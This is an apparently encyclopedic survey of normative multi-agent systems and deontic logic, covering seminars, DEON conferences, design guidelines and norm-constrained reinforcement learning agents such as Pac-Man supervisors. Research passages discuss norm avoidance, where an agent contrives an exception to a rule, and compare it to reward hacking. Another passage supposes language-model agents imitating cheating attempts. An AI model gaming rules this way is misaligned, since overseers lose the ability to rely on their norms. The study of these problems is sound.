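Boella and colleagues had two objections to Jones and Carmo's definition of a normative system. They held first that a normative system is a set of norms and does not contain the agents, and second that the definition rules out agents having any control over the norms. The second objection seems too strong, since Jones and Carmo's wording leaves open who makes the norms.

An online marketplace shows where the four definitions disagree. Suppose it has a rule that sellers ought to ship goods within three days, and consider some variations:

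| Case | Meyer and Wieringa | Jones and Carmo | Normchange | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server ought to answer within a second, and logs an error if it is late | yes | no | no | no |
| The owner sets the three-day limit and fines late sellers, who have no say in it | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sellers' agents can read the limit and change it by vote, but nobody checks deliveries | yes | yes | yes | no |
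| There is no official limit. Agents notice a custom of shipping within two days, tell newcomers about it, suggest changes and stop dealing with slow sellers | yes | yes | no | yes |

The server in the first case is a single program with no choices to make, so only Meyer and Wieringa's definition covers it. They had fault-tolerant software in mind as well as people. Most real marketplaces work like the second case, but neither of the newer definitions covers it because the sellers can't change the rule. One could read "how far" as including "not at all", but then the organisers' second objection to Jones and Carmo would no longer apply.

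The last two cases show how the newer definitions differ. A vote on the limit satisfies the normchange definition, which does not require anyone to look for violations. The custom fails that definition because no normative system specifies how the custom may change, but it satisfies the mechanism design definition because the agents themselves have the tools to recognise the custom, pass it on, revise it and respond to violations.

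The mechanism design definition is very demanding if its list is read literally, since a marketplace that lacked only a way to distribute norms would not meet it. The name is also slightly misleading, because it recalls the economic theory behind Bulling and Dastani's work on sanctions, but the definition mentions neither preferences nor equilibria, and a "mechanism" can be any tool for handling norms.

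Aldo Gangemi, who took part in the 2007 seminar, criticised the normchange definition for detaching the normative system from the multi-agent system. In Gangemi's view, agents use norms as constraints within their own plans, and a shared plan makes a collection of agents a group. The definition's phrase "together with" does suggest that the two systems are separate. The 2007 wording links them more closely by describing a multi-agent system organised by mechanisms for norms.

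### From a legal to an interactionist view

In 2008, Boella and colleagues described the change in wording as part of a shift between two views of norms. On the legal view, an authority issues norms to regulate an open system, and agents comply largely because of sanctions. The agents may make contracts with each other but have little other freedom to create norms. On the interactionist view, which Cristiano Castelfranchi had promoted, norms grow out of the agents' dealings with each other. Agents conform because their goals happen to coincide, they feel part of a group or they share its values. If an agent doesn't conform, blame or exclusion is often enough, without an official penalty.

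The organisers had practical reasons for the shift. In an open system, newcomers may not know the norms, so someone has to communicate them. If a norm has emerged among the agents, the system's infrastructure may not enforce it, so the agents have to notice violations themselves. Online contracts can rely on national law, but virtual communities can usually do so only in serious cases such as fraud. Participants in the 2007 seminar also voted on which scenarios the next generation of systems should address, though the vote reflected researchers' interests rather than practical need. More than half preferred social scenarios, such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, and fewer than 20% preferred electronic commerce with centralised solutions such as electronic institutions.

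Boella and colleagues take their main example from EverQuest, an online game run by Sony. The designers meant a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable. Nearly 200 players joined forces against it, and when they had almost won, Sony stepped in to save it. Players lost trust in the company, even though it let them beat the monster the next day. Boella and colleagues concluded that players form coalitions the designers never planned and that software should support these coalitions. The story is good evidence of unplanned cooperation but weaker evidence that norms emerge, because the players shared a goal for one night and nothing in the story shows that they set themselves any rules.

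The editorial places the shift on a scale of five levels:

1. The designer builds the norms in, and the system enforces them automatically.
2. The system represents norms explicitly, so agents can communicate and negotiate about them.
3. Agents can add and remove norms, following the system's own rules.
4. Norms arise from the agents' social life.
5. Norms create a new moral reality.

Existing systems had reached the first three levels, and the organisers thought research was moving to the fourth. Their ten challenges list the tools a programmer would need at that level. Some are the opposite of what a legal approach would suggest. For example, if more and more sellers ship late, the editorial's advice is usually to change or remove the deadline rather than enforce it more strictly. Another challenge is to let agents voluntarily give up some of their autonomy. In a virtual community that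 bans nudity, a player could let the avatar block any action that would break the ban.

The four papers in the same journal issue, selected from more than thirty, had not moved as far. Only Gangemi's, on what unites a group, is mainly about social life. Of the other three, one resolves conflicts between ranked commands, in the tradition of input/output logic, another rebuilds BOID's agent types in defeasible logic, and the third translates written norms into executable rules.

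### DEON after 1998

Boella and colleagues thought the DEON workshops were also turning from logical relations among norms to agents' decisions and the creation of norms. The workshops' special themes supported this: multi-agent systems in 2004, artificial normative systems in 2006, and security and trust in 2008. DEON and the third workshop on normative multi-agent systems met in Luxembourg in the same week of July 2008. dblp's *International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems (DEON)* lists earlier and later DEON meetings, but has no proceedings for the fifth and sixth workshops, held between Bologna in 1998 and Madeira in 2004.

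| Year | Place | Title of the proceedings | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Madeira | Deontic Logic in Computer Science | Springer |
| 2006 | Utrecht | Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems | Springer |
| 2008 | Luxembourg | Deontic Logic in Computer Science | Springer |
| 2010 | Fiesole | Deontic Logic in Computer Science | Springer |
| 2012 | Bergen | Deontic Logic in Computer Science | Springer |
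| 2014 | Ghent | Deontic Logic and Normative Systems | Springer |
| 2016 | Bayreuth | Deontic Logic and Normative Systems | College Publications |
| 2018 | Utrecht | Deontic Logic and Normative Systems | College Publications |
| 2021 | Munich (online) | Deontic Logic and Normative Systems | College Publications |
| 2023 | Trois-Rivières, Canada | Deontic Logic and Normative Systems | College Publications |

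DEON became a conference in 2008. It dropped "computer science" from its title in 2014, which brought the name close to that of the 1996 volume, *Deontic Logic, Agency and Normative Systems*. In 2016 the proceedings moved from Springer's computer science series to College Publications. The editors also came from a wider range of subjects. They included the linguists Cleo Condoravdi in 2018 and Paul Portner in 2021, and the legal scholar Juliano Maranhão in 2023, alongside computer scientists such as van der Torre. Titles and editors are only rough evidence of what people discussed, but they don't suggest that the conference was turning into a branch of multi-agent systems.

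The organisers of the 2007 seminar wrote that DEON restricted itself to one formal language, whereas multi-agent researchers used anything from game theory to Z, a notation for specifying software. The two communities differed more in their methods than in their members. Six of the seminar's 31 participants edited DEON proceedings between 2008 and 2023.

### Ten guidelines

The best-known product of the 2009 seminar was a list of ten guidelines in Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre's *Normative Systems in Computer Science* (2009). The first three come from the normchange definition, the next three from the mechanism design definition, and the last four from philosophy. The marketplace example again shows what each guideline could prevent.

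| Guideline | A failure it could prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Motivate your choice of definition | Two teams compare results, but one means written rules by "norms" and the other means habits |
| 2. Explain why norms are soft constraints that deserve special analysis | The specification rules out late shipping and so has no use for a late fee |
| 3. Explain why and how norms can change at runtime | The owner has to shut down the market to change the shipping limit |
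| 4. Discuss norms as a mechanism in a game-theoretic setting | The late fee costs less than fast shipping, so every seller ships late |
| 5. Clarify the role of norms in the system | There is a limit, but nobody has the job of checking deliveries |
| 6. Relate "norm" to the legal, social or moral literature | The designer fines sellers for departing from a custom that nobody had enacted |
| 7. Use norms also to resolve dilemmas and coordinate agents | A seller with one item and two buyers learns that letting either down is a violation, but not whom to serve |
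| 8. Distinguish norms from obligations, prohibitions and permissions | The owner wants to end a duty but can't tell which rules produce it |
| 9. Use the deontic paradoxes only as illustrations | A logic handles Chisholm's story but not the market's own contract |
| 10. Consider regulative norms together with other kinds | The rules oblige buyers to pay but don't specify which message counts as a purchase |

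Most of the guidelines specify what researchers should explain, but include no test of whether the explanation is adequate. A paper could satisfy the second guideline by stating that agents can break its norms, even if its software does nothing when they do. *Five guidelines for normative multiagent systems* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2009), a shorter version for a conference on legal information systems, kept only the first five and so left out everything that came from philosophy.

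Eleven years later, van Doesburg and van Engers used the full list to assess their own work in *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT* (2020). Calculemus is a step-by-step method for interpreting laws and other sources of norms, and FLINT is the language for writing down the interpretations. They had used Calculemus-FLINT to work out the tasks of the Dutch immigration service from the Aliens Act, and to settle a dispute over whether taxpayers could withdraw an objection by telephone.

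FLINT describes norms mainly as acts. An act has an actor, an action, an object and a recipient, a precondition that makes it valid, and a postcondition that states what it changes. For instance, an official can grant a permit to an applicant who meets the requirements, after which the applicant has a permit. The postcondition can also create a duty, and if its holder neglects it, further acts of enforcement may become available.

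They judge that the method does well on most of the guidelines, especially the third, because every norm and source has a timestamp. The system can therefore determine which norms applied on a given day, the information missing in the case of the visitor who refused to show a passport before the rule was repealed. The method was weak on the fourth and fifth guidelines because FLINT could not yet represent how agents choose goals, plan how to reach them or judge whether they have succeeded, so it could not treat norms as part of a game.

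The treatment of the philosophical guidelines is less convincing. Van Doesburg and van Engers answer Jørgensen's dilemma by turning a norm into a statement with a truth value, such as "doing X is a valid act in state Y". But a valid act can still be forbidden, as when an auctioneer sells fish below the owner's minimum price. They blame Chisholm's paradox on a lack of conditional norms, although von Wright had introduced a conditional operator in 1956. Their solution is to let Jones compare the outcomes of staying at home and of going without telling the neighbours, but that comparison depends on his goals, which the method did not yet cover.

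They also criticised the list itself. They would merge the fourth guideline with the fifth and the seventh with the ninth, and they would drop the tenth because they think every norm both regulates behaviour and creates institutional facts. Their replacement resembles a list of system components, with entries for interpreting sources, resolving disputes, choosing goals, planning and acting. Resolving disputes is a useful addition, since two officials may read the same statute differently. But the new list has no separate entry for violations, which were the original reason for using deontic logic.

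### Sociotechnical systems

Participants in the 2012 seminar took stock of the field. They worked in seven groups and drafted the chapters of the book *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013). Its opening chapter revises the definitions of 2005 and 2007 and adds one from the social sciences. It does not set the legal view against the social one, since norms may emerge in legal systems too, and it treats what norms are supposed to do in a given system as the more important question.

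Frank Dignum, whose work on autonomous agents had helped to inspire BOID, asked whether normative multi-agent systems did anything useful at all. In the seminar report, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012), he notes that there was no standard way to implement norms, so it was hard to predict how a normative system would behave or to show that it would behave better than one designed without explicit norms. If such systems were more flexible or more modular, researchers should be able to say why. Dignum thought that people outside the field would not use norms until they had precise answers. The ten guidelines don't supply these answers, because none of them calls for a comparison with a system that has no explicit norms.

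Amit Chopra offered one answer at the same seminar. Chopra argued that software engineers still design applications as if one party were in control, even when many independent people and organisations use them. An online bank, for example, provides all the computing, and its customers use it as people use an elevator. Chopra wanted to specify such applications by the relationships between the parties, such as a commitment to lend someone a bicycle, and to let each party keep its own record of those relationships. An electronic institution like AMELI has the central control that Chopra wanted to avoid, because every message goes through the institution's governors.

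By 2015 this had become one of the main themes. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015), Chopra outlines a norm-based theory of sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and software work together, as in healthcare, emergency response and smart cities. Joris Hulstijn, one of BOID's designers, added that compliance tools work only in the right kind of organisation. Hulstijn presented cases in which an unsuitable power structure had led to failure, and suggested building "opposition" into the structure so that those in charge have to account for what they do. Groups at the seminar also looked for a "killer application" for norms. They proposed several, including auditing and cybersecurity, which suggests that they had not found a single decisive one.

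### Responsibility

The organisers announced the last seminar in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). They wrote that earlier meetings had concentrated on enforcing norms and that this one would focus solely on defining, modelling and computing the responsibility of autonomous systems. The change matters for a marketplace in which agents delegate work. If a seller's agent hires a courier's agent and the parcel arrives late, the system can detect the violation and collect the fee without settling whether the seller's agent, the courier's agent or the person who programmed one of them is responsible.

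The group on responsibility was by far the largest, and it spent much of its time on delegation. Its members started from such different assumptions that they later split up to examine different notions of responsibility in selected examples. Another group discussed values as a layer above norms. Values could help determine how acceptable it is to violate a particular norm, which logics that record only whether a violation has occurred cannot do.

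Only five of the seminar's 33 participants had attended in 2007, and some of the new subjects would not have fitted the earlier seminar. One group discussed how to incorporate norms and responsibility into machine learning, where it is usually hard to see how a system reaches its decisions. It considered processing the training data so that the system would learn to follow norms, and combining the learned system with explicit symbolic reasoning, which is easier to regulate and to analyse for responsibility.

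## Norms for learning agents and language models

One proposal from the 2018 Dagstuhl seminar was to combine learned systems with explicit symbolic reasoning, and researchers soon tried this with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many trials, it learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that brings a high total reward.

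A learning agent's total reward leaves out much of what a deontic logic represents. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the character gains 10 points for each food pellet it eats in a maze and loses one point for each step. Two wandering ghosts can kill it, but a "power pellet" makes them scared for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Suppose a designer wants to forbid eating ghosts and deducts 300 points for each one eaten. Eating one ghost then lowers the total by 100 points, as does taking 100 extra steps. The total doesn't show whether Pac-Man broke a norm, or which one, and it creates no duty to make amends.

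"Vegan" Pac-Man, which is forbidden to eat ghosts, became the standard test case after Noothigattu and others used it in 2019. Their agent learned the constraint along with the game and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game. But the norm was implicit in what the agent had learned, so the agent could not justify its choices by pointing to a rule.

### A supervisor for a trained agent

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left the learned policy alone and put a second program in front of it. This supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, whose main developer, Guido Governatori, was one of the group. The ban is about eating ghosts, but Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. Constitutive norms connect the two. Going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or next to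 it. In each turn:

1. The supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and rules.
2. A theorem prover derives which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them.
3. The learned policy picks the best of the remaining actions.
4. If none remains, the supervisor scores every action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and offers the policy those with the highest score.

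*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests over 1,000 games and added new norms. The table shows results for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| No eating ghosts | 100 | 92% | 1,212 | 0 |
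| No eating ghosts | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| No eating ghosts or power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowers Pac-Man's score but does not reduce its wins. Pac-Man obeyed the ban perfectly in the first test but not afterwards, because it sometimes has no lawful move. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this happens only in a passage or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. Anywhere else, two ghosts cannot block every direction.

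In one of these positions they tested a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it does eat a ghost. Before they added the rule, moving towards either ghost was no worse than stopping. With the rule, either move would violate two norms and stopping only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. The score works well here because counting violations is enough, but as in ν-BDI, it treats all violations as equally serious.

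The supervisor also logs violations, and this exposed a gap in the norms. In an early test, a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game marked the ghost as scared before determining which had eaten the other. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule forbade the move. The researchers could add a rule about such cells without retraining the agent.

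The last row of the table shows the main weakness. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but its policy doesn't take the ban on eating them into account. The policy keeps ranking the move through the pellet first, the supervisor keeps removing that option, and the second-best action may be to stop. Pac-Man then stands still until the situation changes or a ghost eats it. The supervisor checks only one action ahead, so it can't steer the agent away from a trap unless a rule covers that trap.

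Neufeld and colleagues found another reason to involve the norms in learning. When they permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had violated the ban, it committed 55 violations in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the simple ban. They attribute the increase to the extra rewards, which drew the learner into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

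*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor in answer set programming. Weak constraints are conditions that a solver may break for a penalty, so they are much like the soft constraints of the 1990s.

### Penalties during training

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld moved the supervisor into training, where it assigned punishments. This version used a smaller maze with one ghost, and its norm was a general duty of benevolence. Further rules had to state that eating a person is not benevolent and what eating the ghost counts as.

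*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) had already offered another way to constrain a learning agent, under a name taken from science fiction. An authority writes its requirements as formulas about how events unfold over time, using its own description of the world, which can differ from the agent's. The agent earns extra rewards when events satisfy the formulas. This causes a problem for norms, because an agent complies with a norm even when the norm doesn't apply to anything it is doing, and so can collect rewards by prolonging its run. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance.

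Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply these normative restraining bolts to agents that learn with neural networks. They trace the idea to Anderson, who defined obligation by means of violation. An obligation to do α whenever β is the case has this violation formula, in which ♢ means "at some point in the run":

- ♢(β ∧ ¬α)

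The formula comes with a penalty, such as 1,637 points for eating a ghost. A program turns the formula into a small automaton that follows the game, deducts the points after each violation, and then resets to detect the next one. Each norm has its own automaton, but the reward is still a single number. The network receives the states of all the automata along with the state of the game, so the agent can learn to behave differently depending on what has happened so far.

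The new tests used a smaller maze and harder sets of norms. These include a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which overrides the ban on eating ghosts. The table compares two standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Each result is an average over 20 trained policies, with 10,000 games per policy.

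| Norms in training | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which it ate none in time | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Ban | PPO | 0.005 | not tested | 89% |
| Ban and duty to eat one | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Ban and duty to eat one | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Ban, duty to eat one, and duty to stop for a turn after eating | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

PPO resolves the conflict by eating one ghost, as the stronger norm requires, and then usually leaving the others alone. When a further norm requires it to give up a turn after eating a ghost, it fails to do so only about three times in 1,000 games. PPO learned this response to a violation, whereas the one-step supervisor could produce it only by intervening. DQN did slightly better than PPO with simpler norms, but it handles the conflict badly and loses most of its games.

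An agent may also commit few violations because it avoids permitted actions along with forbidden ones. In "vegetarian" Pac-Man, the PPO agent ate only 0.02 forbidden ghosts per game, but it also ate only 0.7 permitted ones, compared with 1.8 for an agent without norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that it had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of ghost. The DQN agent made full use of the permission but ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, slightly more than the 0.03 of OFTEN-DEEPRL, which plans with answer set programming. Under the ban without this permission, both PPO and DQN did better than OFTEN-DEEPRL.

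Somebody also has to choose the penalties. Earlier work calculated penalties that enforce a strict order among norms, so that no improvement on a lower norm can justify any extra violation of a higher one. The calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment. A strict order also works badly when every useful action carries some risk. For example, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never drive.

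The 2026 method tries 100 combinations of penalties and scores the resulting behaviour, giving each norm ten times the weight of a norm one priority level lower. This weighting leaves room for trade-offs. The method trains five policies for each combination, and the longest training runs take about five hours on one processor core, so the search for a set of two or three norms can take about 2,500 hours of processor time. If the norms change, the agent has to learn again, whereas the 2021 supervisor only needs a new rule.

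Both methods assume reliable information about what is happening, such as whether Pac-Man has just eaten a blue ghost. A game program can supply this directly, but a delivery robot would have to infer it from camera images, and mistakes would lead to missed or undeserved punishments. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents on pictures of the game, the agents learned the ban on eating ghosts but failed on the sets with conflicting norms. They had difficulty connecting a penalty at 100 points with the much earlier choice that caused it.

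### Obligations as limits on a policy

Using penalties to enforce norms mixes the norms with the agent's mission, whereas Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the two separate in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward the sooner it has reminded someone to take their medication, helped them shower and made breakfast. The fastest order may conflict with what people expect, such as medication after breakfast except on fasting days. A reward for speed would be easy to write, but it would be hard to write one that balances all these expectations correctly.

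*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents a probabilistic descendant of Horty's stit logic for stating norms. As in Horty's logic, an agent ought to see to whatever its optimal actions guarantee, but the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value rather than those that no other action dominates. An obligation can include a probability. For instance, an agent may be obliged to have a probability of at least 0.5 of eventually reaching its goal and avoiding a pit.

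Ordinary policy improvement starts with some policy, calculates the expected reward from each state, and switches to better actions until no switch helps. The new algorithm does this only among policies that satisfy the constraint. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a local optimum, so small changes cannot improve the result, though a very different policy that satisfies the constraint might yield more reward. They demonstrate the algorithm on small sample models, treat other agents as part of the environment's randomness, and leave conflicts between norms for future work.

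The probabilities make these constraints soft in a limited sense. If a robot must avoid a pit with a probability of at least 0.95, its policy satisfies the norm even if it falls in once in every 20 runs. A robot that falls in therefore hasn't violated the norm, and the formula specifies no further duties for it. A contrary-to-duty rule would need something in the individual run to refer to, like the automata in the restraining bolts.

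Makarova and Abbas presented this work at DEON 2025 in Vienna in July. The conference had invited papers on a special theme, "Normative AI", whose aim is "to ensure that AI systems make morally, legally, and socially acceptable decisions" by both symbolic and learning methods. The proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (van Berkel, Ciabattoni and Horty, 2025), contain 20 full papers, three of which have "reinforcement learning" in their titles. In one of the others, according to dblp, Matthias Scheutz and Daniel Little proposed to use simple deontic constraints for "fast norm-conforming" learning. Speed is useful here because the search for penalties can take a long time.

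### Pinocchio and norm avoidance

The third paper deals with norm avoidance, which is also the subject of a chapter in Alcaraz's doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). Leendert van der Torre, one of BOID's designers, supervised the thesis. In Alcaraz's reading, Pinocchio will do anything that brings a reward, and Jiminy Cricket has to tell him right from wrong. Alcaraz bases a design called π-NoCCHIO on this reading, where π is the usual symbol for a policy.

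Pinocchio is a reinforcement learning agent, and Jiminy is a symbolic program that takes account of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. For each norm, the program has a graph of arguments about whether the norm applies. One argument may establish an exception, and another may defeat the exception and reinstate the norm. The program evaluates the graph for the agent's current situation, so people can inspect the reasons for its verdict, even though they can't inspect the learned policy in the same way. The examples include bans on speeding and on stopping on the road. Alcaraz trained agents in four versions of a taxi simulation.

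The design needs explicit norms, and writing down every argument for and against applying them is even harder than writing the norms. Alcaraz therefore adds an algorithm that extracts these arguments from data. Formal guarantees and more complex environments remain future work.

An agent that learns under norms with exceptions may learn to exploit the exceptions. In norm avoidance, an agent gets around a norm by making it inapplicable. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects a reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, the hospital policy lets any doctor download any record in an emergency. A software agent that caused an emergency to get a record would satisfy the policy as written, and its violation count would be zero.

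An agent can also enter such a situation innocently. Alcaraz's tests vary three conditions that help to tell the cases apart:

- whether the agent itself or something outside it made the norm inapplicable
- whether the agent could have reached its goal while the norm was in force
- whether it had a second goal that required it to enter the situation anyway

The case looks worst if the agent brought about the exception, had a lawful alternative and had no other reason to be in that situation. Earlier designs in the tradition help little here, because defeasible deontic logic determines whether an exception holds but not how it came about, and sanctions apply only after a violation.

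### An ambulance, a cyclist and two weights

All these learning agents know, or are given, the facts that determine which norms apply. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) describe an agent that lacks these facts and relies on its beliefs ("doxastic" means concerned with beliefs). Their agent doesn't learn, but chooses the decision with the least weighted norm violation given what it believes.

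An emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind, and the car's sensors can't establish whether there is a cyclist on its right. Two norms are relevant:

- If an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right. Breaking this norm has weight 1.
- If there is a cyclist on the right, do not move right. Breaking this norm has weight 2.

| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is no cyclist | Worst case |
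|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car compares the worst cases and does not move right. If there is no cyclist, this decision was wrong by the objective standard, because moving right would have had no downside. The difference between the worst-case and objective standards resembles the one between subjective and objective oughts in stit logic. With a weight of 3 for the emergency vehicle, the car would move right whether or not there was a cyclist.

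Engesser and Ciabattoni consider the worst case because they see no reason to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. But this gives a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist being there as much weight as a probable one, so a car that can never completely rule out a cyclist would never give way. Cignarale avoids this by using expected values, which works only if the designer can supply the probabilities.

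They show that the two standards agree if the norms refer to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. The first norm becomes "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and you have ruled out a cyclist", and the second "do not move right if you have not ruled out a cyclist". If the agent has not ruled out a cyclist, staying put violates neither norm and moving right violates the second. The two norms can't both apply, so they no longer need different weights. However, the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, and the new wording doesn't count that as a failure.

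Each obligation in the logic concerns a single fact or another norm, never a combination such as "mail the letter or burn it", so Ross's paradox cannot arise. Engesser and Ciabattoni took this restriction partly from the Sanskrit school of Mīmāṃsā, which held that a command has a single goal. The weights handle contrary-to-duty obligations to some extent, since breaking both a primary duty and the duty to make up for it always brings a larger penalty than breaking only the primary duty. When several norms interact, the designer has to choose the weights carefully.

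If every norm and its condition refer only to things the agent controls or has definite beliefs about, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, a problem in which some conditions must be satisfied and others can be broken for a penalty. Good solvers exist for this problem. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so its performance on a realistic traffic code is unknown.

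According to PhilEvents' *18th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the next DEON conference will take place in Hangzhou from 29 June to 1 July 2027, the first in Asia. Its main theme, "Normativity under Uncertainty", covers uncertainty about the facts, about which norms are in force and about the consequences of actions. The Pac-Man supervisor relied on the assumption that the facts and the norms in force were known.

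### Sanctions among language-model agents

No paper title at DEON 2025 mentions language models, the systems behind chatbots and many current software agents. The call for papers mentions them only to regulate how authors may use them. Yet language models raise the same questions, especially when many work together. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on human judgments of their answers.

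Much of the work on normative multi-agent systems assumes that an appropriate response to violations will sustain a norm. In Bulling and Dastani's car park example, a fine makes it rational to pay the fee. On the interactionist view from Dagstuhl, blame or exclusion is often enough to sustain a norm. Both views assume that agents consider what happens to violators. Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, so agents built on them might also imitate each other.

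An agent that saw the system reject another agent's attempt to cheat would conclude that cheating was useless if it calculated its advantage, as Bulling and Dastani's drivers do, but an agent that imitates others might copy the attempt anyway.

Rejection is a weak sanction because it denies cheaters their gain without penalizing the attempt. In this respect it is closer to regimentation, like AMELI's refusal to accept a bid for 0 units, than to a fine of 50 euros. But AMELI also hid rejected messages from the other traders. If agents imitate even failed cheats, hiding such attempts may protect a norm better than rejecting them in public, although people would still need a record of them to find the cheaters.

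Imitation would also complicate the advice from Dagstuhl to change or drop a rule that more and more agents break. If the agents were only copying each other, the spread of violations would not show that anything was wrong with the rule.

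## Why machine ethics and alignment research took little from this tradition

Machine ethics, which took shape in the mid-2000s, is about building machines that can make moral decisions. AI alignment deals with the gap between the goals that designers give an AI system and what people want from it. Both fields need some account of what a system ought to do, and computer scientists had used deontic logic for that purpose since the 1980s. Yet alignment researchers seem to have drawn on it very little, and machine ethicists drew on it mainly through a few people who also worked on deontic logic.

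### Counting references

Two alignment papers are good tests because their subjects are so close to this tradition's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that alignment depends on social norms. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tests whether agents in text adventure games can avoid immoral acts. The table gives hand counts of every entry in the two papers' reference lists and every title in dblp's contents list for DEON 2025.

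| List | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | 79 references | None from deontic logic or normative multi-agent systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 38 references | None from deontic logic or normative multi-agent systems |
| DEON 2025 | 31 titles, including 11 extended abstracts | None contains the word "alignment" |

Three lists can't show how often either field as a whole cited the other. Titles can also hide common ground, since one of the DEON papers is about norm avoidance, which Alcaraz compares to reward hacking. But one might expect a paper about norms with 79 references to cite at least one work from a field devoted to norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite contract lawyers, economists and psychologists who study how toddlers react to rule-breaking. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kant and the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century textbook of Roman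 law, so narrow reading doesn't explain the gap either.

The more recent *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) also reviews deontic logic and normative multi-agent systems under one heading and AI alignment under another, in its survey of earlier work on regulating AI systems. The two parts have no references in common.

### Surgery robots and a smart home

Some machine ethics researchers used deontic logic early on. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello put Murakami's axioms for Horty's stit logic into a proof system, so that a computer could check arguments about what a robot ought to do. Their group's best-known example involves two hospital robots and four ethical codes. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) reuses an example of this kind, with two surgery robots, but translates the codes into standard deontic logic and then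 into a language that existing reasoning programs can process.

Later contacts took place at Schloss Dagstuhl. In 2016 it hosted a seminar called "Engineering Moral Agents", which the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik helped to organise. In 2018 the last seminar on normative multi-agent systems had a working group on ethics and values. *Building Jiminy Cricket*, a 2018 paper by Beishui Liao, Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre, describes the Jiminy advisor, which Alcaraz later used to supervise a learning agent.

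The advisor's task is to combine the norms of several stakeholders when they disagree. In the main example, a smart home with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents or call the police. The stakeholders supply these norms and claims:

- **The parents:** Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour. If a child behaves badly, tell the parents. Once the parents know, do not call the police.
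- **The manufacturer:** Do good to customers, and so do not report them to the police unless the law requires it. Obey the law.
- **The law:** A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally. If there is illegal behaviour, call the police.
- **The teenager:** If the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it is not illegal.

The program turns these into arguments and records which ones attack each other. The teenager argues that the legal rule does not apply, which attacks the law's argument, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the teenager's argument. Two internally consistent positions remain, one containing the law's argument for calling the police and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against it.

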